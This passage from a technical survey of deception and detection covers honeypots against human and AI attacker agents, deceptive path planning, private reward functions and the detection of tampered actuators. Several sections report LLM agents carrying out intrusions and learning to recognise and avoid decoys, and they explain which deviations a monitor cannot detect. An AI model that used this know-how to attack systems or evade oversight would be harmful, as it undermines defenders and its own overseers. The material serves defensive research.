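The decoys seem to have worked mainly by pooling. Half of the machines were fake, and 52 percent of the commands that named a particular machine's address included a decoy's, about what one would expect if testers couldn't tell decoys from real machines. Testers who received the warning knew that decoys might exist but not how to spot one, so the result doesn't contradict Schlenker and colleagues' concern about attackers who know the scheme. The testers also had only a day, though more than half said such a job normally takes at least a week, and they faced no punishment for getting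 caught.

### Decoys against AI attackers

AI agents can now carry out much of an attack by themselves, and early tests suggested that decoys would work on them too. *Perry* (2025), which presents a framework for deception experiments, reports on an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It stole data in two of ten trials without decoys, and in none of ten trials with each of three decoy strategies. This difference is weak evidence, because even if decoys had no effect, both thefts would occur in the trials without them about 6 percent of the time. The agent also directed about 90 percent of its commands at decoys, which is better evidence that they worked.

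That attacker had no special knowledge of honeypots. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested how much such knowledge matters by running two versions of the same agent. Both used the same three open models, tools and networks, and only their instructions differed. One version had to interpret the machines' responses unaided, while the other was told which responses were typical of known honeypots.

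Each version met 1,008 honeypot services over 12 rounds. The version without the explanation correctly identified 19 percent of them, and the version with it identified 97 percent. On a real login service, the informed version raised one false alarm in 142 cases, compared with seven for the uninformed version, so it wasn't simply calling everything fake. Both versions received almost the same telltale responses, but without the explanation the models usually failed to recognise what those responses meant.

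The researchers also asked each agent what it would do next, both with and without a bare warning that honeypots were present. After the warning, the uninformed agent decided to avoid 23 percent of the targets, real and fake, that it had planned to attack, and the informed agent 40 percent. Some of the targets the uninformed agent then avoided may have been real, which would help the defender.

This is compatible with the Tularosa result because the attackers in the two experiments knew different things. The human testers in Tularosa learned only that decoys might exist, which did little to help them. Cordeiro and colleagues' informed agent learned how to recognise decoys, which work only when attackers can't tell them from real systems. The honeypots in that experiment used widely available open-source software, so a defender should assume that attackers can study it, just as Kerckhoffs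 assumed that the enemy would capture the cipher machine. The experiment doesn't show how well the agent would recognise a custom-built decoy, and it measured false alarms on only one kind of real service.

Recognizing decoys, even imperfectly, helps an attacker decide where to spend money. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave agents a $5 budget and a choice of 12 real machines and eight honeypots. Agents that took suspicion into account broke into an average of 3.66 real machines, compared with 2.33 for agents that chose at random, though each average comes from only three runs.

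An AI attacker may also avoid decoys simply because it has no need of them. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, placed decoys near a real weakness, a page that leaked a working access key. A small model found the key, took the protected records and never touched a decoy. Ghifiardi then put a fake key on the page where the real one had been, and ran 60 sessions with another small model to separate the effect of the decoy from the effect of repairing the leak:

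| Defence | Records stolen | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| Leak repaired | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Repairing the leak was enough to prevent the theft. The fake key added detection, which lets a defender cut off an intruder before it finds another weakness. Many decoy experiments have no comparison group with the leak repaired and no decoy, so their results can overstate how much protection the decoy adds beyond the repair.

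Decoy-based detection assumes that legitimate users never touch the decoys. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent already had the correct key but used a fake one it found, and the system locked it out. For this reason, Ghifiardi recommends temporary, narrowly targeted responses, and lockouts in the experiments lasted 15 minutes.

Redirecting a detected attacker may give more lasting protection than relying on the attacker to prefer the decoy. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a honeypot helps to identify an attacking agent, and a router then sends all of that agent's later requests to an isolated copy of the service. Any working attack the agent then develops damages only the copy. Knowing about this arrangement wouldn't by itself get an identified attacker back to the real service, but an attacker who recognised the honeypot might avoid being identified.

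## Hiding a destination or objective from an observer who knows the planner

Hiding a vehicle's destination is harder than hiding a database among decoys, because the vehicle must eventually reach its destination and every turn gives an observer some evidence of where it is going. More generally, anyone who watches a system act can try to work out what its owner wants. An observer who knows the environment, such as a street map, needs only the mover's goal or reward to predict the rest of its behavior. Planners can disguise the goal or reward, but many disguises stop working once the observer knows how the planner chooses them.

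### Inferring a goal from movement

The warehouse intruder started from the rewards and calculated the robot's policy. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. It takes a record of states and actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. One common version assumes that the mover follows a path $\tau$ with a probability that rises with the path's total reward, then finds the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded paths most likely:

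$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_j \log P(\tau_j \mid \theta), \qquad P(\tau \mid \theta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} r_\theta(s,a)\Big).$$

Often many reward functions explain the same behaviour. An intruder who sees the warehouse robot always head for the north room learns that a step in that room is worth more than a step in the south room, but not how much more.

Goal recognition is a narrower problem, in which the observer has a list of possible destinations and asks which one best fits the movement so far. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, model an observer who expects fairly efficient routes but allows for some randomness. In a simplified form, this observer's belief in destination $G$ is

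$$P(G \mid \text{path}) \propto P(G)\, e^{-\Delta_G/\alpha}.$$

Here $\Delta_G$ is the detour the mover must have made if it is going to $G$. It equals the distance travelled so far, plus the shortest remaining distance to $G$, minus the shortest distance from the start to $G$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much inefficiency the observer expects.

Classical goal recognition assumes that the mover acts nearly optimally, as Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*. The version of inverse reinforcement learning above makes a similar assumption. Deceptive planners exploit this assumption by taking routes that would be efficient for some other goal. They can't mislead an observer who expects the mover to wander at random, but such an observer also learns nothing from watching. In that case, Savas and colleagues' planner takes the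 shortest route.

### A cash truck with two banks

Cao and colleagues give the example of a truck carrying cash through a city while potential robbers watch its route. Suppose the streets form a grid. Bank A is six blocks north and three blocks west of the depot, and bank B is six blocks north and three blocks east, so each is nine blocks away. The robbers know the map and think the two banks are equally likely destinations.

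A truck going to A could feint by driving six blocks north, two blocks east and then five blocks back west. After the first block east, the truck has made a two-block detour if it is going to A, and none if it is going to B. With $\alpha = 1$, a gang that expects efficient routes puts the odds at $e^2$, or about 7 to 1, in favour of B. After the second block east, the odds are about 55 to 1.

If the company always feints, though, a truck bound for B starts by turning west. A gang that knows this reads each turn the other way round. The alternative is for every truck to drive six blocks north and only then turn towards its bank. The three rules compare as follows:

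| Rule | Blocks driven | Odds on the correct bank after the first sideways block, if the gang expects efficiency | Blocks left when a gang that knows the rule can identify the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the bank at once | 9 | 7 to 1 | 8 |
| Drive north, then feint towards the other bank | 13 | 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Drive north, then turn towards the bank | 9 | 7 to 1 | 2 |

The shared road is a form of pooling. Until the routes divide, even the informed gang has only a 50% chance of guessing the right bank. Using the shared road adds no distance here because it lies on a shortest route to both banks. From a depot directly south of bank A, using the same road would lengthen the trip to A from six blocks to 12.

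Feints work on people who see a route only once. Savas and colleagues showed each of 320 people part of one route on a small map and asked which of two goals the mover was heading for. Their feinting routes produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route. Since each participant saw only one route, they had no chance to learn the rule behind the feints.

The researchers also planned a drive through Manhattan using real traffic speed data. When the plan had to give the vehicle an 80 percent chance of arriving within 40 minutes, the vehicle crossed town towards a false destination before turning to the true one. With a 30-minute limit, it had no time for this detour and took the shortest route.

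### A gang that allows for feints

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, study an observer who allows for possible deception when planning. In the truck example, the gang can post one robber at either bank for each block the truck drives, and can't move the robbers afterwards. The truck tries to meet as few robbers as possible.

The gang's best strategy is surprisingly simple. It keeps track of $c_t$, the closest the truck has come to the likelier bank so far. If the truck's latest move had length $w$, the gang posts the next robbers at that bank with probability

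$$\frac{c_{t-1}-c_t}{w},$$

and otherwise at the other bank. On a street grid, this means posting a robber at the likelier bank only when the truck gets closer to it than ever before.

The two banks are equally likely in the example, so the gang can track either one. Suppose it tracks A. A truck bound for A then meets nine robbers whether it drives straight there or makes the 13-block feint, because both routes cover the same nine blocks of new progress. A truck bound for B meets only three robbers if it uses the shared road, since the gang posts the first six at A. If it first feints two blocks west, it meets five. Feinting therefore uses more fuel without reducing the number of robbers for either destination. Using the shared road lowers the average to six robbers, from the nine the truck would meet if the gang knew its destination.

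Rostobaya and colleagues prove that a mover heading to the more likely destination cannot do better on average against this observer than its direct distance, which was 15 on one of their test maps. Only movers heading to the less likely destination benefit from concealment.

When one destination is more likely than the other, a shared road alone doesn't make the odds even, so the mover has to randomise. Suppose 60 percent of trucks go to bank A and 40 percent to bank B. If a third of the trucks bound for A leave the shared road at an early junction, the trucks still on it are split evenly, with 40 percent of all trucks going to each bank. Knowing these proportions doesn't help the gang, as with the equilibrium policies in Hespanha's games.

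The researchers compared strategies on grids with randomly placed obstacles, with 200 maps per obstacle density. Against the equilibrium observer, ambiguous routes did better than feints, but the equilibrium mover did better than both. Savas and colleagues had tested only feints on people because earlier research had found them more deceptive than ambiguous routes. Whether feints or ambiguous routes work better evidently depends on whether the observer expects deception.

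### Three ways to disguise a reward

Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, extend the idea from destinations to rewards. They define three forms of deception:

- Diversionary deception leads the observer to any wrong conclusion about the goal.
- Targeted deception leads the observer to a particular wrong conclusion.
- Equivocal deception makes a false goal look as likely as the real one.

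All three start from the linear program for the optimal policy and its visit counts $x(s,a)$, except that later visits count for less. The planner adds a term for deception to the reward:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{diversionary:}\quad & \max_x \sum r x + \beta \sum (x-x^*)^2\\
\text{targeted:}\quad & \max_x \sum r x - \beta \sum (x-x_{\text{tar}})^2\\
\text{equivocal:}\quad & \max_x \sum r x - \beta\,(X_{\text{goal}}-X_{\text{decoy}})^2
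\end{aligned}$$

Here $x^*$ is the honest policy's visit counts, $x_{\text{tar}}$ is a pattern that would suggest the chosen false goal, and $X_{\text{goal}}$ and $X_{\text{decoy}}$ are the total visits to the real and false goal states. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on deception.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network of five machines. Each machine could be normal, targeted, exploited or breached, and could wait, defend itself or reset. The adversary saw the states and actions in 500 recorded runs of 500 steps each, estimated the rewards by inverse reinforcement learning, and attacked the machine that seemed most important. It didn't suspect deception. With one real machine and four decoys, the version of the adversary that used a neural network made these choices in 100 trials:

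| Deception | $\beta$ | Attacked the real machine | Attacked the chosen decoy | Reward kept, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99 or 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 | no particular decoy chosen | 98.0% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 | 100 | 99.9% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 | 64 | 99.98% |

The last column gives the lower figure from the two networks tested for each form.

Kim and colleagues prove that the reward lost is at most proportional to $\beta$, so an owner can limit the loss in advance. The bound can be much higher than the actual loss. For diversionary deception in a network with two real machines, it allows a loss of about a third at $\beta = 0.4$, but the loss in simulation was less than 1 percent. Putting more weight on deception doesn't always make it more effective. With one real machine, the adversary found it in 42 of 100 trials when $\beta$ was 0.9.

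The loss in reward is probably small partly because the decoys in this example earn only 1 percent of the rewards of a real machine, so making them behave differently sacrifices very little. A single truck has no decoys, so it would have to mislead the observer through its own behavior.

Kim and colleagues leave adversaries who expect deception to future work, but we can roughly predict how each form of deception would fare. Suppose the adversary knows the algorithm, $\beta$ and everything about the network except which machine is real and which decoy the planner has chosen. With five machines, there are only 20 possible combinations, so the adversary can compute the deceptive policy for each one and compare it with the recorded behaviour. If two combinations produce different behaviour, 250,000 recorded steps should normally be enough to tell them apart.

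Targeted deception would therefore fail for the same reason as the truck's feint. Diversionary deception would usually fail too, because the planner's departures from the honest policy depend on which machine is real. Even an adversary who knew only the result in the table could raise its chance of success from zero to one in four by ruling out the top-ranked machine.

Equivocal deception could still work after disclosure, but only if the real machine and the decoy behave identically. The formula equalises only the total visits to two sets of states, so the machines can differ in other ways, and the results suggest that they did. At $\beta = 250$, the adversary attacked the decoy in 81 of 100 trials, whereas two indistinguishable machines should have split the attacks about evenly. An adversary who knew about this bias could attack the machine it ranked second and would hit the real one in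 about 81 of 100 trials.

### Not knowing what the observer believes

The methods so far assume that the planner knows how the observer reasons. In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) measured how much a deceiver loses without that knowledge. They included the observer's belief in the MDP's state, so the best deception is the policy with the highest expected reward in the enlarged MDP.

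In one example, robbers earn 10 for every step they spend at a bank while the police suspect a different one, and lose 10 for every step there while the police suspect the right one. Whenever the robbers move, the police may switch their suspicion to a bank the robbers have just moved closer to. Robbers who go straight to a bank and stay there eventually lose 10 a step. The best deceptive policy is to stay until the police suspect the right bank, approach another bank until the police suspect that one, and then return. This policy earns about 3.9 a step on average.

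The average falls to about 3.5 if the robbers know only a range for how fast the police change their minds and plan for the worst case within it. It falls about as far if they are unsure how much a successful robbery pays. It falls further if they can't see what the police currently believe. Part of that extra loss may come from the method, because Ornik and Topcu could only approximate the best policy in this case. Their robbers also ignored the obvious clue that a loss of 10 at the bank means the police suspect it.

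These police have no memory of earlier robberies, so the same trick works on them indefinitely. Police who knew the robbers' policy would expect them to return after every feint.

A mover can avoid relying on the observer's beliefs by planning for the worst case. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with deception when the observer can block one of several roads. The deceptive planner tries to make the observer block a road that matters little, while the conservative planner assumes the observer will always choose the most damaging block.

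In two small grid worlds, deceptive routes were as short as conservative ones or shorter when the observer acted at the moments its choice depended most on the mover's position. When it acted at other times, the results were mixed. Older deceptive planners sometimes wasted distance by feinting towards destinations the observer couldn't block. In all these tests, the observer expected efficient routes. The conservative plan's guarantee doesn't depend on that expectation, so it also holds against an observer who knows the planner.

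### An observer who learns from each trip

An observer doesn't need a leaked copy of the planner to find out how it behaves. Cao and colleagues study what happens when the observer learns the destination after every trip. Each round of their experiment has three steps:

1. The mover drives to one of five possible destinations. The observer sees the first 40 to 60 percent of the route and gives each destination a probability.
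2. The observer then receives the whole route and the true destination, and updates a small neural network.
3. The mover receives the observer's probabilities and adjusts its own policy.

The researchers repeated the 400-trip experiment 100 times. Before the first trip, they trained the observer on shortest routes, so it initially assumed efficient routes.

An older method that keeps its routes ambiguous did well at first, because the observer had seen few deceptive routes. Its advantage then declined steadily, and by the last trip the observer could identify the destination early in the route. The method had kept largely to the same paths. A route that seems ambiguous to someone who expects efficiency can still differ from the routes to other destinations, and an observer who has seen enough trips learns to tell them apart.

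A planner that only adjusted its policy after each trip also became less effective, because it was always adapting to the observer's previous predictions after the observer had already changed them. Cao and colleagues' own planner, Deceptive Meta Planning, makes the same adjustment after each trip but also updates the starting point for future adjustments after every two trips. The aim is a policy that can change quickly as the observer learns.

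This planner kept the observer's belief in the true destination lower than any other method throughout the 400 trips, though its routes were slightly longer. But the observer still learned. In a second test, pirates chased the mover by heading for the destination the observer thought most likely. They caught the mover more often when the observer had already seen more trips. This happened with every planner, but the capture rate rose most slowly with Deceptive Meta Planning.

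The planner also needs feedback that a real mover would rarely get. A cash company might infer the robbers' best guess from where they were waiting, but it wouldn't see the probability they gave to each bank. Cao and colleagues argue that their planner works by anticipating how the observer will learn, and support this with a proof that relies on a second-order term. To save computing time, the version they tested used a first-order approximation, which omits that term. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the planner did better because it anticipated the observer's learning or because its routes were more varied.

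The observer was also fairly weak. It updated its network once per trip, using only the latest route, and knew nothing about the planner's algorithm. An observer who knew the algorithm could simulate the planner's adjustments in advance.

Pooling works better against an observer who learns from past trips. If a gang must choose a bank after seeing 60 percent of the truck's nine-block trip, it has seen the truck only on the shared road. No matter how many trips the gang has recorded, it can learn how often the company visits each bank but not which bank this truck is going to.

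### Adding noise to the rewards

Differential privacy provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the observer expects. In *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) apply it by adding random noise to the rewards and then computing the optimal policy for the noisy rewards.

They call two reward functions adjacent if they differ in a single entry by at most $b$. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair $r$ and $r'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

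$$P[\mathcal{M}(r)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,P[\mathcal{M}(r')\in S] + \delta.$$

When $\delta$ is zero, this implies, by Bayes' rule, that no observation can change anyone's odds between $r$ and $r'$ by more than a factor of $e^\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 1.3$ the factor is about 3.7, so an observer who starts with even odds can become at most 79 percent sure. A small positive $\delta$ allows for rare outputs that reveal more.

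The definition compares the probabilities of a given algorithm's outputs, so the guarantee holds even if the observer knows the algorithm and the noise distribution. Only the noise actually drawn has to stay secret, like a cryptographic key. The guarantee also covers everything that anyone later computes from the noisy rewards, including the policy, the mover's actions, and any conclusions an observer draws from them, even with inference methods that don't exist yet.

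Benvenuti and colleagues use noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{b}{2\epsilon}\left(z+\sqrt{z^2+2\epsilon}\right),$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta$. In simulations with $\epsilon = 1.3$, the noise reduced the total reward by as little as 5 percent on average.

When several agents share a reward, the amount of noise needed depends on who adds it. If each agent adds noise before sending its rewards to a central planner, a standard deviation of about 2.5 is enough for $\epsilon = 1$, however many agents there are. If the central planner adds it afterwards, ten agents in one of the paper's examples need a standard deviation of 66,174, because each agent's reward then affects the entries for every combination of the other agents' actions.

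Noise is better at hiding small differences in reward than at hiding a destination. Suppose the cash truck's reward is 1 for reaching the correct bank and 0 for reaching the other, with $b = 1$, $\epsilon = 1.3$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The standard deviation of the noise is about 2. If the truck goes to whichever bank has the higher noisy reward, it goes to the wrong one on about 36 percent of trips. Benvenuti and colleagues give guidelines for choosing rewards so that important goals keep their rank after noise is added. If the reward for the correct bank were 10, the truck would almost always reach it. But with $b$ still at 1, the guarantee would cover only small changes in that reward, and the gang could still tell which bank was correct.

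The company also has to keep the same noise for as long as the rewards stay the same. If it drew fresh noise every day, the gang could average the noise out. After ten days, the limit on the change in the odds would have grown from $e^{\epsilon}$ to $e^{10\epsilon}$, which is more than 400,000 at $\epsilon = 1.3$.

*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) reports that a deceptive planner hid its reward function better than a learning method based on differential privacy. It also found no clear relationship between the learning method's noise setting and the reward it earned, which makes the trade-off between privacy and reward hard to control. The tests measured how well particular techniques could recover the reward function. They don't show how well the deceptive planner would hide it from an observer who adapts the technique to that planner, which is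 the case that differential privacy covers.

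## Detecting a tampered actuator that knows the controller's policy

An observer who records enough of a machine's behaviour can tell apart two policies that lead to different behaviour, so an owner can use such records to check that the machine is following orders. Santi and colleagues study a controller that sends an action to an actuator at each step and then sees the system's next state. The controller can't see which action the actuator carried out, and it learns the average reward only at the end. An attacker who knows the policy and the environment model, and also sees the current state, may have taken over the actuator.

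Suppose a controller in the warehouse office sends commands to the patrol robot by radio, and doorway sensors report which room the robot is in. The robot's onboard computer is the actuator. The attacker can change what the robot does but not what the sensors report.

### What the states can reveal

Under a policy $\pi$, the system moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability

$$T_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a).$$

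The state-transition matrix gives the probability of each next state, given the current state. A deviation from the controller's policy is stationary if it uses the same action probabilities every time a given state comes up. Santi and colleagues prove that a controller with unlimited data detects a stationary deviation if and only if the deviation changes the state-transition matrix.

If the system keeps returning to every state, the observed transition frequencies converge to the true transition matrix. If that matrix differs from the one the policy should produce, someone has changed the actions. If the two matrices are the same, a tampered robot and an untampered one produce any given record with the same probability, so no test can distinguish them.

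For example, the robot can patrol with its camera on or off. Switching the camera off doesn't affect where the robot goes, so the door sensors would never reveal it. The owner would discover the loss only when the reward for the whole shift came in.

Comparing commands two at a time will miss some hidden deviations that we would want to spot in advance. Suppose that three commands send the robot to the north room with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, whichever room it is in now. If the robot should always use the second command but instead picks the first or third with equal probability, it still goes to the north room 80 percent of the time.

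Santi and colleagues give a test for whether tampering can be detected from the system's transitions. For each state, the designer lists the next-state probabilities of every action as a column of a matrix. If no column is a weighted sum of the others, every change of policy in that state changes the transition probabilities. A system with more actions than states always fails the test, but tampering may still be detectable. For example, suppose a robot moves between two rooms using three commands, and the controller always orders the one most likely to lead to the north room, which does so with probability 0.9. Any use of the other two commands lowers the robot's share of time in the north room.

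There is a similar result for linear control systems. According to *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), Pasqualetti and colleagues showed in 2013 that attacks on sensors and actuators are undetectable when they excite only the system's "zero dynamics", internal motions that don't show in its measured output.

The theorem applies only to stationary attacks. An attacker who interferes for just ten steps leaves the long-run frequencies unchanged, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the controller will notice. Santi and colleagues can ignore such attacks because they measure harm by the long-run average reward, which ten bad steps don't affect, but ten steps may be enough for a burglar.

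### Why hiding the policy helps little

A controller can't hide its random choice of action from its own actuator the way a patrol can hide its choice from an intruder, because the actuator needs the command to carry it out.

The actuator can also reconstruct the policy from the commands it receives. If the policy is deterministic, one visit to a state reveals the controller's command there. For a random policy, the actuator can estimate the probability of each command by counting how often it receives it. After 100 visits to a state, the estimate for a command given half the time has a standard error of five percentage points. The attacker doesn't need the policy for the simplest deviations. It can switch off the camera unnoticed if it knows that the camera has no effect on the robot's movements.

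An attacker who has tampered with the actuator needs to know the environment's transition probabilities to tell which substitute actions are undetectable. Keeping the environment model secret would give some protection, because a badly chosen substitute leaves traces. But the undetectable substitutes exist whether or not the attacker knows about them, and the designer can use the same model to find them. Assuming a fully informed attacker therefore means checking for all of them in advance, rather than relying on the attacker's ignorance.

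### How quickly tampering shows

Controllers never have unlimited data, so they also need to know how fast the evidence builds up. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how quickly an observer can tell data from one probability distribution apart from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ it is $\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, in bits. Santi and colleagues use a version for Markov chains, which averages over the states:

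$$D_K = \sum_s \tau^*(s)\sum_{s'} T^*(s,s')\,\log_2\frac{T^*(s,s')}{T^{\text{adv}}(s,s')}.$$

Here $T^*$ is the transition matrix with an honest actuator, $T^{\text{adv}}$ is the transition matrix with a tampered one, and $\tau^*(s)$ is the share of time the honest system spends in state $s$.

Suppose that the controller knows what the tampered policy would be and keeps the chance of a false alarm below a fixed level. Let $\beta_n$ be the smallest chance of missing the tampering that any test can then achieve after $n$ steps. Santi and colleagues prove that, if $D_K$ is finite,

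$$\lim_{n\to\infty} -\frac{1}{n}\log_2 \beta_n = D_K.$$

This limit is called the error exponent. For large $n$, it means that the chance of a miss is roughly $2^{-nD_K}$.

Take the two rooms as the states, and suppose that each command has the same effect in both. The prescribed command sends the robot to the north room with probability 0.8 and to the south room with probability 0.2. The attacker replaces it with one that makes the two rooms equally likely. The divergence is

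$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.278 \text{ bits per step}.$$

Each step multiplies the chance of a miss by about $2^{-0.278}$, or 0.82, so the chance falls to roughly 1 percent in 24 steps. A substitute closer to the prescribed command takes much longer to detect:

| Substitute's probabilities (north, south) | Divergence per step | Steps until about 1% of cases are missed (asymptotic estimate) | Steps for at most 1% misses and 5% false alarms |
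|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.278 bits | 24 | 40 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.037 bits | 179 | about 300 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.010 bits | 658 | about 1,100 |

Halving the difference in probability, from 0.1 to 0.05, makes detection take nearly four times as long.

The third column is only an asymptotic estimate, because the error exponent gives a rate of decline and leaves out terms that matter less as $n$ grows. The last column is calculated from the number of visits to the south room, exactly for the first row and with a normal approximation for the other two. After 24 steps, a controller that raises the alarm at seven or more visits to the south room misses the first substitute only 1.1 percent of the time, but it also raises a false alarm on an untampered robot 19 percent of the time.

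Watanabe and Hayashi (2014), in *Finite-length Analysis on Tail probability for Markov Chain*, prove how large the main correction is. If $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a false alarm, then

$$-\log_2\beta_n = nD_K + \sqrt{nV}\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $V$ measures how much the evidence varies from step to step and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For any $\alpha$ below one half, the correction is negative, and it grows as false alarms become rarer. The estimates of 24 and 179 steps are therefore too low for an owner who can't afford to stop an honest robot.

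The weights $\tau^*(s)$ also affect the result. If the attacker interferes only in a state that the system occupies 5 percent of the time, and the substitute there differs by 0.278 bits, the average is only 0.014 bits per step, and the estimate rises from 24 steps to 478. A wrong action may do the most damage in rare states, such as emergencies.

### Looking for tampering of an unknown kind

In practice the controller doesn't know which substitute to expect. For this case, Santi and colleagues use a test that measures the divergence between the observed transition frequencies and those of an honest actuator, and raises an alarm if the divergence reaches a threshold $\eta$. The chance of a false alarm falls roughly as $2^{-\eta n}$. They prove that no other test with the same limit on false alarms has a better error exponent for misses, whichever stationary deviation the attacker uses.

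A fixed threshold can make the controller miss substitutes that behave almost like the honest actuator. With $\eta = 0.05$ bits, the chance of a false alarm in the two-room example halves about every 20 steps. By the asymptotic formula, the controller misses the even substitute about 1 percent of the time after 63 steps, compared with 24 steps for a test designed for that substitute. But a substitute with frequencies 0.7 and 0.3 is only 0.041 bits away from honest behaviour, which is below the threshold, so the controller becomes more likely to miss it the longer it observes. Lowering the threshold as data accumulate avoids this, but false alarms then become rare more slowly.

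The controller also doesn't know when tampering might begin. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves a lower bound on the average delay of any detector that limits its total chance of ever raising a false alarm. For some starting times, the delay must be at least of the order of

$$\frac{\ln(t_0/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)},$$

where $t_0$ is the time of the change, $P$ is the distribution before it and $Q$ the one after. The later the attack starts, the longer it can last before the detector notices, although the delay grows only with the logarithm of the starting time. Classical detectors avoid this growth by accepting a false alarm every so often. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves a delay guarantee for changes in a two-state Markov chain like the one in the example.

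### Choosing commands, sensors and policies

Tampering is easier to detect when the actions have more distinct effects. The designer could remove a command that moves the robot almost exactly as another does, or add measurements to the state. For example, a camera uses power, so if the state included a battery reading from a meter that the onboard computer can't alter, a robot with its camera off would be easier to detect. An additional measurement can't reduce the KL divergence, because ignoring part of a record never makes two distributions easier to tell apart.

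Measuring the actions or rewards directly is usually more effective. When an observer can see a player's actions, *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) bounds the expected detection time by

$$\frac{\log b + C}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $b$ is the strength of evidence required for an alarm, $C$ is a constant, and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence between the two policies. The policies themselves only have to differ in what the player does, so the bound applies even if the actions have identical effects on the state.

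Suppose a separate sensor in the warehouse reports whether the camera is on and is wrong 5 percent of the time. Its readings for a camera that is always off differ from those for one that is always on by 3.8 bits per step, so the asymptotic estimate of the time to detection is about two steps. If the attacker switches the camera off in only one step out of ten, the difference falls to 0.062 bits per step and the estimate rises to 107 steps. Without the sensor, neither attack could be detected. The sensor has to be independent of the robot's computer, since an attacker who controls the computer could otherwise make it report the expected readings.

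Santi and colleagues add that a controller shouldn't choose its policy on reward alone. A policy with a slightly lower reward may be better if the deviations close to it do less harm. For example, suppose that patrol A earns 10 a step, but a deviation that is too small to notice in time would cut this to 4. Patrol B earns 9, and the worst such deviation would cut it to 8. If the owner thinks the attacker has taken over the robot with probability $q$, B is the better choice when

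$$9 - q > 10 - 6q,$$

which means when $q$ exceeds 0.2.

They don't offer a method for finding such a policy. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) studies a closely related problem, in which a supervisor gives an agent a reference policy and sees the agent's transitions but not its actions. The supervisor wants one that achieves the supervisor's own task with a required probability and makes the transitions of any policy that achieves a known harmful task look as different as possible from those of the reference policy.

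In their example, the supervisor can choose between two acceptable actions. One leads to the harmful outcome about 10 percent of the time even if the agent is honest, so an agent content with that rate doesn't have to deviate. The other never leads to it when the agent obeys, so the divergence is infinite and a single harmful outcome proves that the agent disobeyed. But this proof comes only after the harm, so it protects the system mainly if the agent fears getting caught.

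Finding the best reference policy is difficult in general because the problem is nonconvex, so a solver can stop at a policy that is better than similar policies but worse than a very different one. Karabag and colleagues propose an iterative method that is not guaranteed to converge, and a simplified version that needs only a linear program. The supervisor also has to know which harmful task to guard against. An owner worried about several tasks would have to compare policies for each.

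### Short missions and attackers who must learn

Santi and colleagues leave two cases for later work. The first is a short horizon, where error exponents predict error rates poorly. The warehouse robot's shift lasts only ten steps on average. With ten steps of data, the false-alarm and miss rates of the best possible test add up to 29 percent for the even substitute and 70 percent for the one with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, compared with 100 percent for a test that ignores the data. To do better, the controller would have to combine records from many shifts, which helps only if the attacker is still there.

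For longer or more complicated records, an exact calculation may be impractical. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which holds for any length of record. If $D_n$ is the divergence of the whole record in bits, the two error rates of any test satisfy

$$\alpha_n + \beta_n \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,2^{-D_n}.$$

For ten steps and the even substitute, the inequality gives a lower bound of 7 percent, well below the true value of 29 percent. A controller can use the inequality to rule out a plan that relies on too little data, but not to show that the data is sufficient.

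The second open case is an attacker who must first learn the model. Two papers on learning attackers give some idea of what to expect, but their attackers can also falsify the state readings, which even a fully informed attacker can't do in Santi and colleagues' case. Knowing the model therefore matters more in those two papers. An attacker who knows the system perfectly can invent readings with exactly the right statistics, and the controller can't detect them without another secret, such as a random signal added to its commands.

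*Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti, 2020) considers a linear system whose controller knows the dynamics. The attacker eavesdrops to estimate the dynamics, then takes over and sends fake readings. Errors in the estimate make those readings slightly wrong, and the detection time is inversely proportional to the resulting KL divergence per step. For a wide range of learning methods, an attacker who wants to stay hidden twice as long must eavesdrop for roughly twice as long.

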